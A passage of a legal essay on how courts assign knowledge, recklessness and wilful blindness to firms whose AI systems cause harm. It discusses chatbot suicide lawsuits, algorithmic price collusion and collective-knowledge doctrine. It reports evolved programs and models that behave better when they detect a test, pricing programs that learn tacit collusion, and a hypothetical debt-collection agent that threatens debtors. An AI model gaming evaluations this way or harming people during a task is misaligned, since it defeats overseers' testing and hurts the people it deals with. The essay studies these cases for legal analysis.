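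The computer scientist Charles Ofria found a version of this trick that nobody had written. He was breeding small computer programs that copied themselves and sometimes mutated, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured it in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds still went up, because the surviving programs had evolved to hold off copying when they received the test's inputs. Ofria's deletions had favoured any program that did this.

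Suppose a developer's model behaves well when a conversation looks like a test and worse when it looks real. From the outside, this resembles the Volkswagen software, but it doesn't support the same inference about the developer's intent, because ordinary training can produce the pattern without anyone wanting it. At first, the developer may have been only careless in designing its tests, or not careless at all.

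The comparison with Volkswagen becomes fair again once an employee notices that the model behaves better in tests than with customers. If the developer then gives a regulator the test results as a true picture of how the model behaves with customers, it is making a statement it knows is misleading, however the model came to behave that way. Investigators would try to establish when an employee noticed the gap and who was told.

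### Prices that stay high with no agreement

When a firm uses an AI system that learns to set prices, even proof of what the firm knew may not be enough to show illegal price-fixing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits competitors from agreeing to keep prices high, but it allows a firm to watch its rival's prices and decide on its own to match them.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations in which simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in competition with each other. Each program's reward was its own profit, and the programs had no way to communicate except through their prices. Their profits typically ended up 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. The programs had in effect learned to punish undercutting. When the researchers forced one program to cut its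 price, its rival cut too, and both prices then climbed back over the next few rounds.

If two sales directors had worked out that arrangement over lunch, prosecutors would have a conspiracy case, but here the directors never discussed it. A director who is delighted to discover what his program is doing knows that prices are high and wants them to stay high, but he still hasn't agreed to anything with anyone.

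The simulations were much simpler than a real market, and the programs needed an enormous number of rounds to learn. But Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied real petrol stations in Germany that had a single local rival, and found that margins rose if both stations had apparently adopted pricing software, but not if only one had. That is consistent with the simulations, although the researchers couldn't inspect the software.

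Prosecutors have more evidence to examine when competitors use the same supplier. Hilbert mentions allegations that landlords coordinated rents through a shared pricing algorithm. If each landlord gave the supplier private data knowing that its rivals were doing the same, a court could look for an agreement in those human decisions without having to find one in the software.

### The chatbot lawsuits

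Lawsuits over chatbots are now testing these arguments, but most are at an early stage, and judges have decided very little about the facts. The oldest prominent case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. Google remained a defendant because it allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

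The judge in Garcia's case said she was "not prepared to hold" that chatbot output was speech "at this stage", in the words that Hilbert quotes, and she was assuming that Garcia's allegations were true. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) overstates this ruling when it says she rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so a jury will probably never decide what the company knew.

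*Raine v. OpenAI* bears more directly on intent. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August, alleging that Sam Altman had moved up the release of the model, GPT-4o, to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They amended their complaint in October. According to Ostrovsky (2025), their lawyers said the amendment changed the allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

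Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* relies heavily on documents that OpenAI published to support its new allegations. From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. Under the Model Spec, the model was to give distressed users space to feel heard and "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section about taking extra care. The Raines allege that OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged.

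OpenAI plainly rewrote the rules intentionally, but that doesn't show that it wanted anyone to die or was practically certain that someone would. Wanting engagement wouldn't show that it wanted a death either, since a death doesn't increase engagement. Consistent with this, the Raines' amended complaint lists product liability, negligence, unfair competition and two claims arising from the death, but no intentional tort.

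The published rules also contain evidence in OpenAI's favour. The May 2024 version told the model to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources. The amended complaint acknowledges that the February 2025 version said ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm", although *News Alert* (2025), a publicity sheet for the family, presents the February change as downgrading the ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care. Someone at OpenAI might have sincerely believed that a blunt refusal would make a desperate person feel worse. The Raines answer that clinicians have since recommended that a chatbot should immediately say it isn't human and direct the person to a crisis line.

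Recklessness is a more plausible finding than purpose, and it would depend on what OpenAI knew between the two rule changes. The Raines allege "on information and belief" that internal data from that period showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises and self-harm. Lawyers use that phrase when they suspect something but can't yet document it. If the data exist, and the people who approved the February change had seen them, the case for recklessness becomes much stronger.

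The Raines' allegations about testing seem to support negligence more than deliberate harm. They say that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. That would show that he knew the testing was incomplete, but not that he knew about this particular danger. They also infer from a document OpenAI published in August 2025 that the company had originally tested GPT-4o on single questions. The model scored 100% for self-harm instructions on those, but 73.5% in longer conversations, which are closer to how people use it. The lower score supports a negligence claim because it suggests that a reasonable developer would have tested long conversations before release. But if the perfect score was all OpenAI had in May 2024, it is some evidence that the company honestly believed the model was safe.

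Timing also matters for OpenAI's statement, made on the day the suit began, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The company wrote that it had learned this "over time". If it learned this before April 2025, the statement helps to prove that it was aware of the risk while Adam was using ChatGPT. Otherwise, the statement is weak evidence of the company's state of mind towards him.

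In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed misuse and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. It also said the chatbot had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. There is no reported finding yet on what OpenAI knew or intended.

The Raines may be able to increase the damages without proving that OpenAI meant any harm. California allows punitive damages for "malice", which includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. That is closer to recklessness than to purpose, although claimants must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Juries sometimes find malice in cases about learned systems. Hilbert reports that in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a suit over the design of Instagram and YouTube, a California jury found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". The claims concerned design choices such as maximising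 engagement and failing to verify ages. The verdict is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Bathaee's argument, because a jury could judge those choices without working out why an algorithm had recommended any particular video.

The suits over the Florida State University shooting are more complicated because the user committed the crime. A survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In September, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

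That argument is at its strongest if "known" means that an employee knew about this particular man. OpenAI might still have known that some users would seek help with planning violence, and that its safeguards sometimes missed them. Such knowledge could support a finding of recklessness or negligence about the safeguards, but it would be a poor basis for saying that the company should have warned anyone about him. (Whether the program's own processing of his messages could count as the company's knowledge is a separate matter.)

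In October OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of the suits. It argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the court agrees that ChatGPT isn't a product, the claimants can't rely on strict product liability and will depend more on showing fault. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow has argued that the company can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. No ruling on OpenAI's motions has been reported.

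State governments have mostly taken another route and sued over what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued first, in June, and its attorney general said that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states rely partly on whistleblowers, who they say gave the company reason to know of the dangers. Iowa has added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

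These remain allegations. The one notable ruling so far is about which court should hear Florida's case. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

A claim about misleading statements avoids much of the difficulty that Bathaee describes, because the state doesn't have to show that anyone expected a particular reply from ChatGPT. It can compare what the company said about safety with what its employees were telling each other at the time, and both were written by people. Florida is also seeking civil penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The state's consumer-protection statute allows these only for "willful" violations, but a violation counts as willful if the defendant knew *or should have known* that its conduct was deceptive.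 So Florida could win penalties for willful deception by proving what other areas of law would call negligence.

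## Choosing not to look

Much of the evidence in these cases exists only because somebody ran a test, read a complaint or wrote a memo. A manager who suspects that her AI agent is threatening debtors might therefore feel safer if nobody checked. But under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can often treat a person as if she had known a fact if she strongly suspected it and took steps to avoid confirming it.

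### A secret compartment and a copied fryer

The leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell said that a stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive a car over the border. He told a federal agent that he thought there was probably something illegal in the car, so he looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He found nothing and assumed the border officers wouldn't either. He noticed an unexplained space in the trunk but didn't investigate it. The car had a secret compartment holding 110 pounds of marijuana.

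Jewell was guilty under the statute only if he possessed the marijuana "knowingly". The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him even if he did not know about the marijuana, as long as his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge.

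Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, objected in dissent that the judge hadn't told the jury that a conviction required Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs. A child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may deliberately leave it unopened, but he is innocent unless he has reason to think there are drugs inside.

The US Supreme Court included that requirement when it defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case (opinion on FindLaw). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, wanted to supply deep fryers to an American firm. In Hong Kong, it bought a fryer that was made by the French company SEB and had no US patent markings, and it copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to look for patents without telling him about the copying, and he missed SEB's patent.

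The Court set two requirements for wilful blindness: the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. It held that a jury could find that Pentalpha met both. Pentalpha's chief executive knew that products made for overseas markets don't usually carry US patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for him to withhold information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

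Wilful blindness, unlike recklessness, requires that a person think the bad fact is likely and avoid finding out whether it is true. *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022) describes wilful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable motive.

It is less clear when a failure to investigate counts as avoidance. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Roberto Macias* (2015), a man who had moved money for a drug cartel said he thought the money came from smuggling people. The court ordered a new trial on the drug conspiracy charge because he had lacked curiosity but hadn't avoided anything. It gave the example of a commuter who suspects that something illegal is going on in a house. He is avoiding the truth if he changes his usual route so that he won't pass the house, but not if the house is down a side street and he never goes to look. The court added that failing to ask may count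 as avoidance where a person has a duty to know.

The Ninth Circuit (2017) was more willing to infer avoidance in a case about methamphetamine hidden in cheese wheels. It repeated its earlier statement that "a failure to investigate can be a deliberate action".

### Four ways for a firm not to know

In four hypothetical versions of the debt-collection firm, the agent threatens debtors in 1 conversation out of 200, and nobody at the firm has finished a test that would show it.

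Suppose first that nobody thought of testing for threats. Then nobody believed that threats were highly probable, and nobody had a suspicion to avoid confirming. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Pacific Hide & Fur Depot, Inc* (1985) is a close parallel. A jury had convicted a scrap company and its yard manager over electrical capacitors that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. The manager knew transformers could contain PCBs, but nobody had warned him about capacitors. He left many of them leaking in plain view even though he knew federal inspectors were investigating. The court reversed the convictions because nothing suggested he had purposely avoided the truth. A firm that tested its agent for foul language and never thought about threats may likewise be negligent, even grossly so, but it isn't wilfully blind.

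Now suppose the manager cut the test from 400 transcripts to 50 to save money. This will usually fail both requirements, because she thought threats were possible rather than highly probable and her reason was the budget. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2019) requires that the person refused to inquire in order to avoid legal liability, so laziness and ordinary negligence aren't enough. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth, but not that he did so to secure a defence.

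As Ramakrishnan notes, First County Bank alleges in one of the suits over ChatGPT that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. If that is true, Microsoft knew the testing was incomplete, but it was wilfully blind to a particular danger only if somebody there also thought that danger was highly probable.

Cost is not always a convincing explanation for not looking, however. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Charles Yi* (2013), the chief executive of a property company remarked while walking through an old apartment complex that the ceilings must contain asbestos. The seller supplied a binder of test results that confirmed it. Yi turned down a $437,000 proposal to remove the asbestos, and later had the ceilings scraped at $1,500 a unit by a contractor who said nobody had told him about the asbestos.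 Yi testified that he had never read the reports. The court held that a jury could find that he had deliberately avoided the truth. Saving money explains why he turned down the proposal, but not why he left the reports unread, since he could have read them at almost no expense.

The time and money needed to find out are therefore useful evidence of motive. A manager who cancels a three-month study to save $500,000 has a believable explanation. The manager who skipped an afternoon's check, after an engineer told her an earlier version had threatened people, has a much weaker one. If she thought the new version would probably do the same, a jury might find her wilfully blind, not just reckless.

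The clearest case is a manager who stops a test when bad results appear. Say the testers planned to read 400 transcripts and found 2 threats in the first 60, and the manager then ordered them to stop. She had strong grounds to expect more threats in the other 340, and she stopped the test deliberately. Unless she has another explanation for stopping it, both requirements are met.

The company in the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Robert H. Hopkins* (1995) had to send weekly samples to a laboratory, and its permit limited their zinc content. According to trial testimony, when the company's own Tuesday test showed too much zinc, Hopkins had the sample thrown away and another taken on Wednesday, and in 54 of 78 weeks the laboratory's sample was taken after Tuesday.

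A prosecutor might not need to prove wilful blindness against the manager who stopped the test, because she actually knows that the agent makes threats and has avoided learning only how often. Kennedy, who dissented alone in *Global-Tech*, pointed out that evidence of wilful blindness is often evidence of actual knowledge too. Her best defence would be that two threats were enough to send the agent back for retraining. That is a good reason to stop, provided somebody tested the retrained agent.

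Suppose the manager strongly suspects a problem but has no tool that could confirm it. Simons says that someone who couldn't have learned the truth may be reckless for going ahead but isn't wilfully blind. The Singapore Court of Appeal reached the same view in the case of a man who had brought drugs from Nigeria in a suitcase. It held that wilful blindness requires "reasonable means of inquiry" that would have led him to the truth, and found no basis for saying he had been wilfully blind.

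### Facts that nobody could yet establish

In a wilful blindness case involving an opaque learned system, it matters which fact the firm couldn't establish. Perhaps nobody can explain why the agent threatens people, but anyone can count the threats, and an offence is more likely to depend on them than on the mechanism. So a firm can't escape a finding of wilful blindness about its agent's conduct just by showing that the model's workings are unreadable.

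Rare behaviour is harder to check for, since the firm would need about 600,000 transcripts without a threat to rule out a rate above one threat a month. The Singapore Court of Appeal expects a means of inquiry to be reliable, appropriate to the level of suspicion, and able to produce an answer within a reasonable time. Having people read 600,000 transcripts probably fails that standard, but having another program search them for words like "arrest" might meet it.

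Testing before release may also reveal nothing about a model that behaves well only when a conversation looks like a test, so a manager who skips the testing hasn't avoided anything she could have learned that way. But once customers start using the model, their conversations will show how it behaves, and she can be wilfully blind if she refuses to look at them.

A manager can't destroy the means of finding out about harm and then use their absence as an excuse. Kennedy's dissent in *Jewell* mentions the classic English example of an innkeeper who believes that people are gambling in his back room and arranges never to go in. A manager who suspects that threats are being made on calls and turns off call recording for that reason does much the same thing.

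One of the doctrine's two limits concerns results. The *Model Penal Code* confines its high-probability rule to existing facts, because the result of an act is still in the future when the person acts. Simons reports that courts haven't applied wilful blindness to results either. The manager can be wilfully blind to the agent's present tendency to threaten debtors, but probably not to a heart attack that one of them has next month.

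The other limit is that a vague suspicion isn't enough. In *Manifest Shipping*, an English marine insurance case that the Singapore Court of Appeal quotes, Lord Scott said that the suspicion must be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". This requirement may protect developers more often than the lack of tools does, because early on they often feel a general unease about what a model might do but have no particular failure in mind.

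Suppose instead that the manager's suspicion is specific and strong, but she has no way to check it. Under *Global-Tech* she isn't wilfully blind, because she didn't avoid finding out. But the *Model Penal Code*'s high-probability rule doesn't require avoidance, so she can still *know* that the agent makes threats. That seems right, since a person can be responsible for acting on a fact she is nearly sure of, even if she can't test it.

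A weaker suspicion could still make the release reckless, and her lack of a tool wouldn't be much of a defense. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that released a dangerous model would invite punitive damages if its defense were that it had no way to reduce the danger.

### When ignorance pays

Wilful blindness covers people who are nearly sure of a fact and avoid confirming it, but not a firm that has a moderate suspicion and decides not to investigate. Such a firm may have good financial reasons not to.

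Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, explains why companies have reasons both to audit themselves and not to. Audits help them run efficiently and prevent crimes by employees. But many corporate offences depend on what the company knew, so an audit can make it a crime to continue conduct that was lawful before. If an audit finds false statements in a firm's invoices, the firm can no longer send them out innocently. American sentencing guidelines give companies some credit for policing themselves, but Diamantis cites research by Jennifer Arlen that found the credit is often too small to offset the greater chance of getting caught.

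Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about tort liability and AI developers. Market pressure already discourages firms from looking for risks, because bad findings hurt their reputation, and lawsuits discourage them further. A record of careful testing can help a firm show that it took reasonable care, but it also gives claimants evidence that the model can cause the harm and that the firm knew it, which can expose the firm to punitive damages. The Raines' suit, for example, relies on test scores that OpenAI itself published.

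He thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals. Regulators can demand tests, reports or recalls from the makers of those products, while society depends heavily on AI developers to discover what their models might do. He sees no reason to think these firms are much more altruistic than other manufacturers, though he doesn't assume they care only about money.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability, under which developers would pay for harm whatever they knew, would at most partly solve this problem. Evidence of bad conduct would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Claimants would still have to prove that the model caused their injury, so firms would still gain by not creating evidence of that. Suppose a developer is choosing how to release a model that criminals might use for cyberattacks. If it lets anyone download the weights,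 victims will find it hard to prove which model the attacker used, but if it keeps the model on its own servers, it will have logs that could help them. Strict liability would reward the riskier release, whereas under negligence the developer at least has to worry that a court will call that choice careless.

Some invented figures show when a firm would prefer ignorance. Suppose the debt-collection firm can test its agent for $50,000 before release, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the agent regularly threatens debtors. Such an agent would cost debtors $3 million, but most of them never sue, so the firm expects to pay only $1 million in compensation if it releases the agent without knowing about the threats. If it releases the agent after a test reveals them, it expects to pay $4 million, including punitive damages. Retraining would remove the threats but cost $1.5 million, mostly in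 lost revenue.

| Choice | Cost if the agent is harmless (60%) | Cost if it makes threats (40%) | Average cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | $0 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Test, and retrain if necessary | $50,000 | $1,550,000 | $650,000 |
| Test, and release regardless | $50,000 | $4,050,000 | $1,650,000 |

By choosing not to test, the firm saves an average of $250,000 but causes debtors to lose an average of $1.2 million. Testing and retraining would cost $650,000 in total and prevent those losses.

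Information is normally useful, or at least harmless, because people can ignore it, but ignoring a bad test result would raise the firm's expected liability from $1 million to $4 million. Abolishing punitive damages wouldn't lead the firm to test in this example, because it would then rather pay $1 million in compensation than $1.5 million for retraining, and the $50,000 test would be wasted. The firm would test voluntarily only if retraining cost less than $875,000. Firms therefore have the most reason to avoid testing when a problem is expensive to fix and its victims seldom sue.

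The firm's 40% estimate is probably too low for wilful blindness, although *Global-Tech* doesn't give a percentage. It may well be high enough for recklessness. If an employee had written the estimate down, claimants could use the memo to seek punitive damages even without a test. The firm's saving therefore depends partly on keeping its suspicions vague.

### Making it worth looking

The law could penalise the failure to test. In the example, the firm would test if its expected liability for an untested agent that made threats rose from $1 million to more than $1.625 million. Some scholars want criminal law to move in this direction. Simons describes Alexander Sarch's proposal that wilful blindness should require breaching a duty to inform oneself before acting. A Singaporean law article, *Culpability in the Misuse of Drugs Act*, calls for a new offence that describes more accurately what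 the wilfully blind person failed to do, which seems more honest than saying she knew something she didn't.

Negligence law already lets a claimant argue that a reasonable firm would have tested the agent, but she must also show that the missing test would have prevented her injury, perhaps because the firm would have retrained it. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, thinks this requirement will often defeat claims about opaque models. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often required less proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless and the usual rules would shut out a whole class of claimants.

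A bigger difficulty is deciding how much testing is enough. A firm could satisfy a loosely worded duty by reading 50 transcripts, which would probably miss threats that occur at a rate of 0.5%. A duty that is too strict could also do harm. Sarch describes a drug company that declines to study a danger to a few patients because the delay would deprive many others of a valuable treatment. Even if that decision is wrong, it is close to being justified, and it would be unfair to treat the company like one that knowingly poisoned people.

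Another option is to protect good-faith testing, which would help most where a repair is imperfect. In a variation of the example, retraining costs only $300,000 but leaves a few threats, for which the firm expects to pay $100,000 in compensation. It also expects to pay $700,000 in punitive damages, because the test proves that it knew of the problem. Testing now costs $490,000 on average, compared with $400,000 for not testing, so the firm still chooses not to test. If the law barred punitive damages against firms that tested honestly and made a reasonable repair, the average cost of testing would fall to $210,000, and the firm would test.

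The protection would have to be narrow, and it should depend on what the firm did with its test results. If firms could keep all their results out of court, a manager could discover the threats, release the agent unchanged, and hide the best evidence against her.

Ramakrishnan prefers that the law require testing before release, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate risks properly. This is probably the most direct solution, because firms could no longer lawfully save money by staying ignorant. It works best for dangers that regulators can identify in advance. California and New York now require the largest developers to adopt safety protocols against certain serious crimes that a model might commit on its own, but those statutes are aimed at catastrophes and probably wouldn't cover a debt collector's threats.

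A duty to test would also make wilful blindness easier to prove. The Seventh Circuit found nothing unnatural in Macias's silence because his work for the cartel didn't require him to know where the money came from. A manager with a statutory duty to test her agent couldn't make that argument. If she believed it was probably threatening people and skipped the test, a jury could treat the omission as a deliberate step to avoid the truth.

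## What a company knows when its employees each know a part

In the debt-collection case as first described, the testers knew about the 2 threats in 400 transcripts, the complaints desk knew about the 30 reports, and the engineers knew that the system was rewarded only for money. None of them had avoided learning the rest, so no individual was wilfully blind. A company has no mind, so a court deciding what the firm knew has to start with what these people knew. It then needs rules of attribution, which determine whose acts and states of mind count as the company's.

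### Whose mind counts

The main American rule is *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Judges borrowed it from tort law, and the US Supreme Court applied it to crime in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a case about illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The Court saw "every reason in public policy" for fining a corporation because of its agents' knowledge and intent. Today, a company is guilty of an employee's crime, whatever her rank, if she committed it within the scope of her job and meant to benefit the company. Diamantis explains that courts have weakened both conditions, so a company can be guilty even if the employee ignored its explicit instructions.

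The rule is stricter about who must have the guilty state of mind. According to *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026), prosecutors have to show that at least one employee satisfied every element of the offence. That is difficult in a large organisation, which Diamantis compares to an assembly line where a worker needs to know how to tighten his own bolts but not how to build a car. A factory has a lead engineer who understands the whole process, but a large corporation often has nobody like that, and its executives may know the least about daily operations.

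English courts traditionally looked at far fewer people, finding a company guilty only if someone who counted as its "directing mind and will" had the necessary *mens rea*. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, Lord Reid said this normally meant the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers. A later case against Barclays narrowed the group further, since even a chief executive might not qualify if the full board had to ratify the transaction.

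Parliament has since made companies liable for crimes committed by many more people. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company was guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager committed it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced that rule with one that covers every criminal offence (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability to all offences*, 2026).

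A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests that regional managers and heads of divisions could qualify, but courts have not yet decided how far the term extends. British prosecutors, unlike American ones, don't have to show that the manager meant to benefit the company, so in principle a company could be guilty of a fraud against itself. Good compliance procedures are no defence. The new rule also covers crimes of carelessness, and Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives gross negligence manslaughter by a senior manager as the clearest example. By May 2026, prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version.

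An American court could attribute to the debt-collection firm what its testers and complaints staff know. These employees are probably not senior managers, so a British prosecutor would have to show that someone like the head of collections had personally committed the offence. Liability in both systems normally depends on finding one guilty person, and the firm may not have one.

### Thirty-one withdrawals

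The best-known American attempt to get around this problem is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer, handed a teller two to four cheques at once. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but the teller paid him the total in a single bundle, which always came to more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

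Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two of the bank's former head tellers. The jury acquitted the three people of the charges it had to decide and convicted the bank of 31 felonies.

The offence required a wilful failure to report, so the bank had to know about the duty and intend to disobey it. The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find knowledge. First, if any one employee knew in the course of her job that withdrawals like McDonough's were reportable, the bank knew it too. Second, under the collective knowledge doctrine, the bank knew if several employees each knew part of the reporting requirement and the parts added up to the whole, because "the bank's knowledge is the totality of what all of the employees know".

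The judge instructed the jury separately on wilfulness, and again gave it two ways to find it. Either an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". On indifference, she told the jurors to consider how the bank had informed its staff about the law, checked their compliance and responded to warnings.

On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction on knowledge allowed a jury to convict it for negligently maintaining a poor communications network. The First Circuit disagreed, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work, and that a company can't plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the information. The court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

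Yet prosecutors had plenty of evidence that didn't depend on combining what different employees knew. A former teller testified that Patricia Murphy, a head teller, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff speculated that he was a bookie and suspected him of splitting his cheques to avoid the reporting rule. Branch managers and head tellers had been told in a May 1983 memo to report multiple transactions that came to more than $10,000 in a day.

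Nyquist and colleagues therefore read the decision as resting on Murphy's state of mind, with the discussion of collective knowledge contributing little. That reading is plausible but incomplete. The First Circuit also said that the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable could amount to flagrant indifference, and the jury had acquitted Murphy of aiding the offence. The verdict doesn't show which ground the jurors relied on.

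The fine was $1.24 million, according to Hersh's *Silent Partners*, a reader's letter to the Los Angeles Times. The maximum was $500,000 for each felony, or $15.5 million in total. The bank also paid a civil penalty of $31,000, or $1,000 for each missing report, according to Zagaris's *Bank of New England Fined for Violations of Bank Secrecy Act* (1988).

### Scraps of innocent knowledge

In a civil case, *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused to let a jury add up knowledge in this way. The company, known as SAIC, was advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. Meanwhile, it was working for two firms on a project that involved recycling such material, and one of its vice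 presidents sat on the board of a trade association that lobbied for recycling standards.

The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. It argued that SAIC's invoices were false because the company had broken its promises about conflicts of interest. The jury agreed, and also found a breach of contract. It awarded $78 for the breach and almost $2 million for the knowingly false claims. The trial judge tripled the false-claims award, as the statute requires. With penalties, SAIC owed about $6.5 million, nearly all of which depended on the finding that it had acted knowingly.

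The trial judge had told the jurors to treat the employees' knowledge "as if it was added together and combined into one collective pool". They could find that SAIC had acted knowingly if the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims.

The D.C. Circuit held that this was a mistake. Congress had defined "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but meant to exclude honest mistakes and ordinary negligence. Under the instruction, SAIC could be liable because two departments failed to talk to each other, even if it had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court quoted an earlier Fourth Circuit decision that criticised "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who might never have met.

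The SAIC court distinguished *Bank of New England* on two grounds. The wrongful intent in that case had come from specific employees, whereas SAIC's jury could find a guilty state of mind from employees' pooled knowledge alone. The First Circuit had also worried that companies would escape liability by dividing up what they knew, but the False Claims Act already addresses that. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the government can argue that it was deliberately ignorant or reckless. The government must then prove how the company organised itself, which is harder than listing what various people knew.

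The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial instead of ruling for SAIC outright. A jury could have found against the company based on evidence that some individual employees knew about both the promises and the other clients, but the court couldn't be confident that this jury had done so.

### Facts add up more easily than intentions

Courts disagree about aggregation, but the disagreement is narrower than these two cases suggest. Most of the decisions that Nyquist and colleagues collect either allow aggregation only for knowledge of facts or reject it altogether:

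| Court | Type of case | Adding up knowledge | Adding up intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Circuit, *Bank of New England* (1987) | Criminal | Allowed | Jury had to find a wilful employee or flagrant indifference |
| New York federal trial court, *First Equity* (1988) | Civil | Not disputed | Rejected |
| Pennsylvania federal trial court, *LBS Bank* (1990) | Criminal | Allowed | Rejected |
| Fourth Circuit, *Westinghouse* (2003) | False Claims Act | Rejected as proof of a guilty state of mind | Rejected |
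| D.C. Circuit, *Science Applications* (2010) | False Claims Act | Rejected as proof of a guilty state of mind | Doubted in earlier cases |
| Massachusetts Appeals Court, *Springfield Terminal* (2011) | Criminal | Allowed | Rejected, and for recklessness too |

There is good reason to treat knowledge and intent differently. If one employee knows the reporting limit and another knows how much cash a customer took, their knowledge can be combined to establish whether the withdrawal had to be reported. But if neither employee wants to break the law, combining what is in their minds doesn't produce an intent to break it.

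The closest thing to an exception is the prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, for violating pipeline safety rules. A prosecutor told the grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges, that it could find a wilful violation from the actions of all the company's employees. In 2015 the judge refused to dismiss the charges over this. But at trial he told the jury that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had.

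In that 2015 ruling, the judge relied on older cases about trucking companies that ignored safety rules. Nyquist and colleagues point out that those rules required the companies to do something specific, the courts treated plain indifference as wilful, and the facts suggested deliberate disregard. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against the debt-collection firm if a statute required it to monitor its agent for threats and punished plain indifference to that duty. The reasoning would be much less useful if the statute required an intention to threaten people.

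### What the debt-collection firm knew

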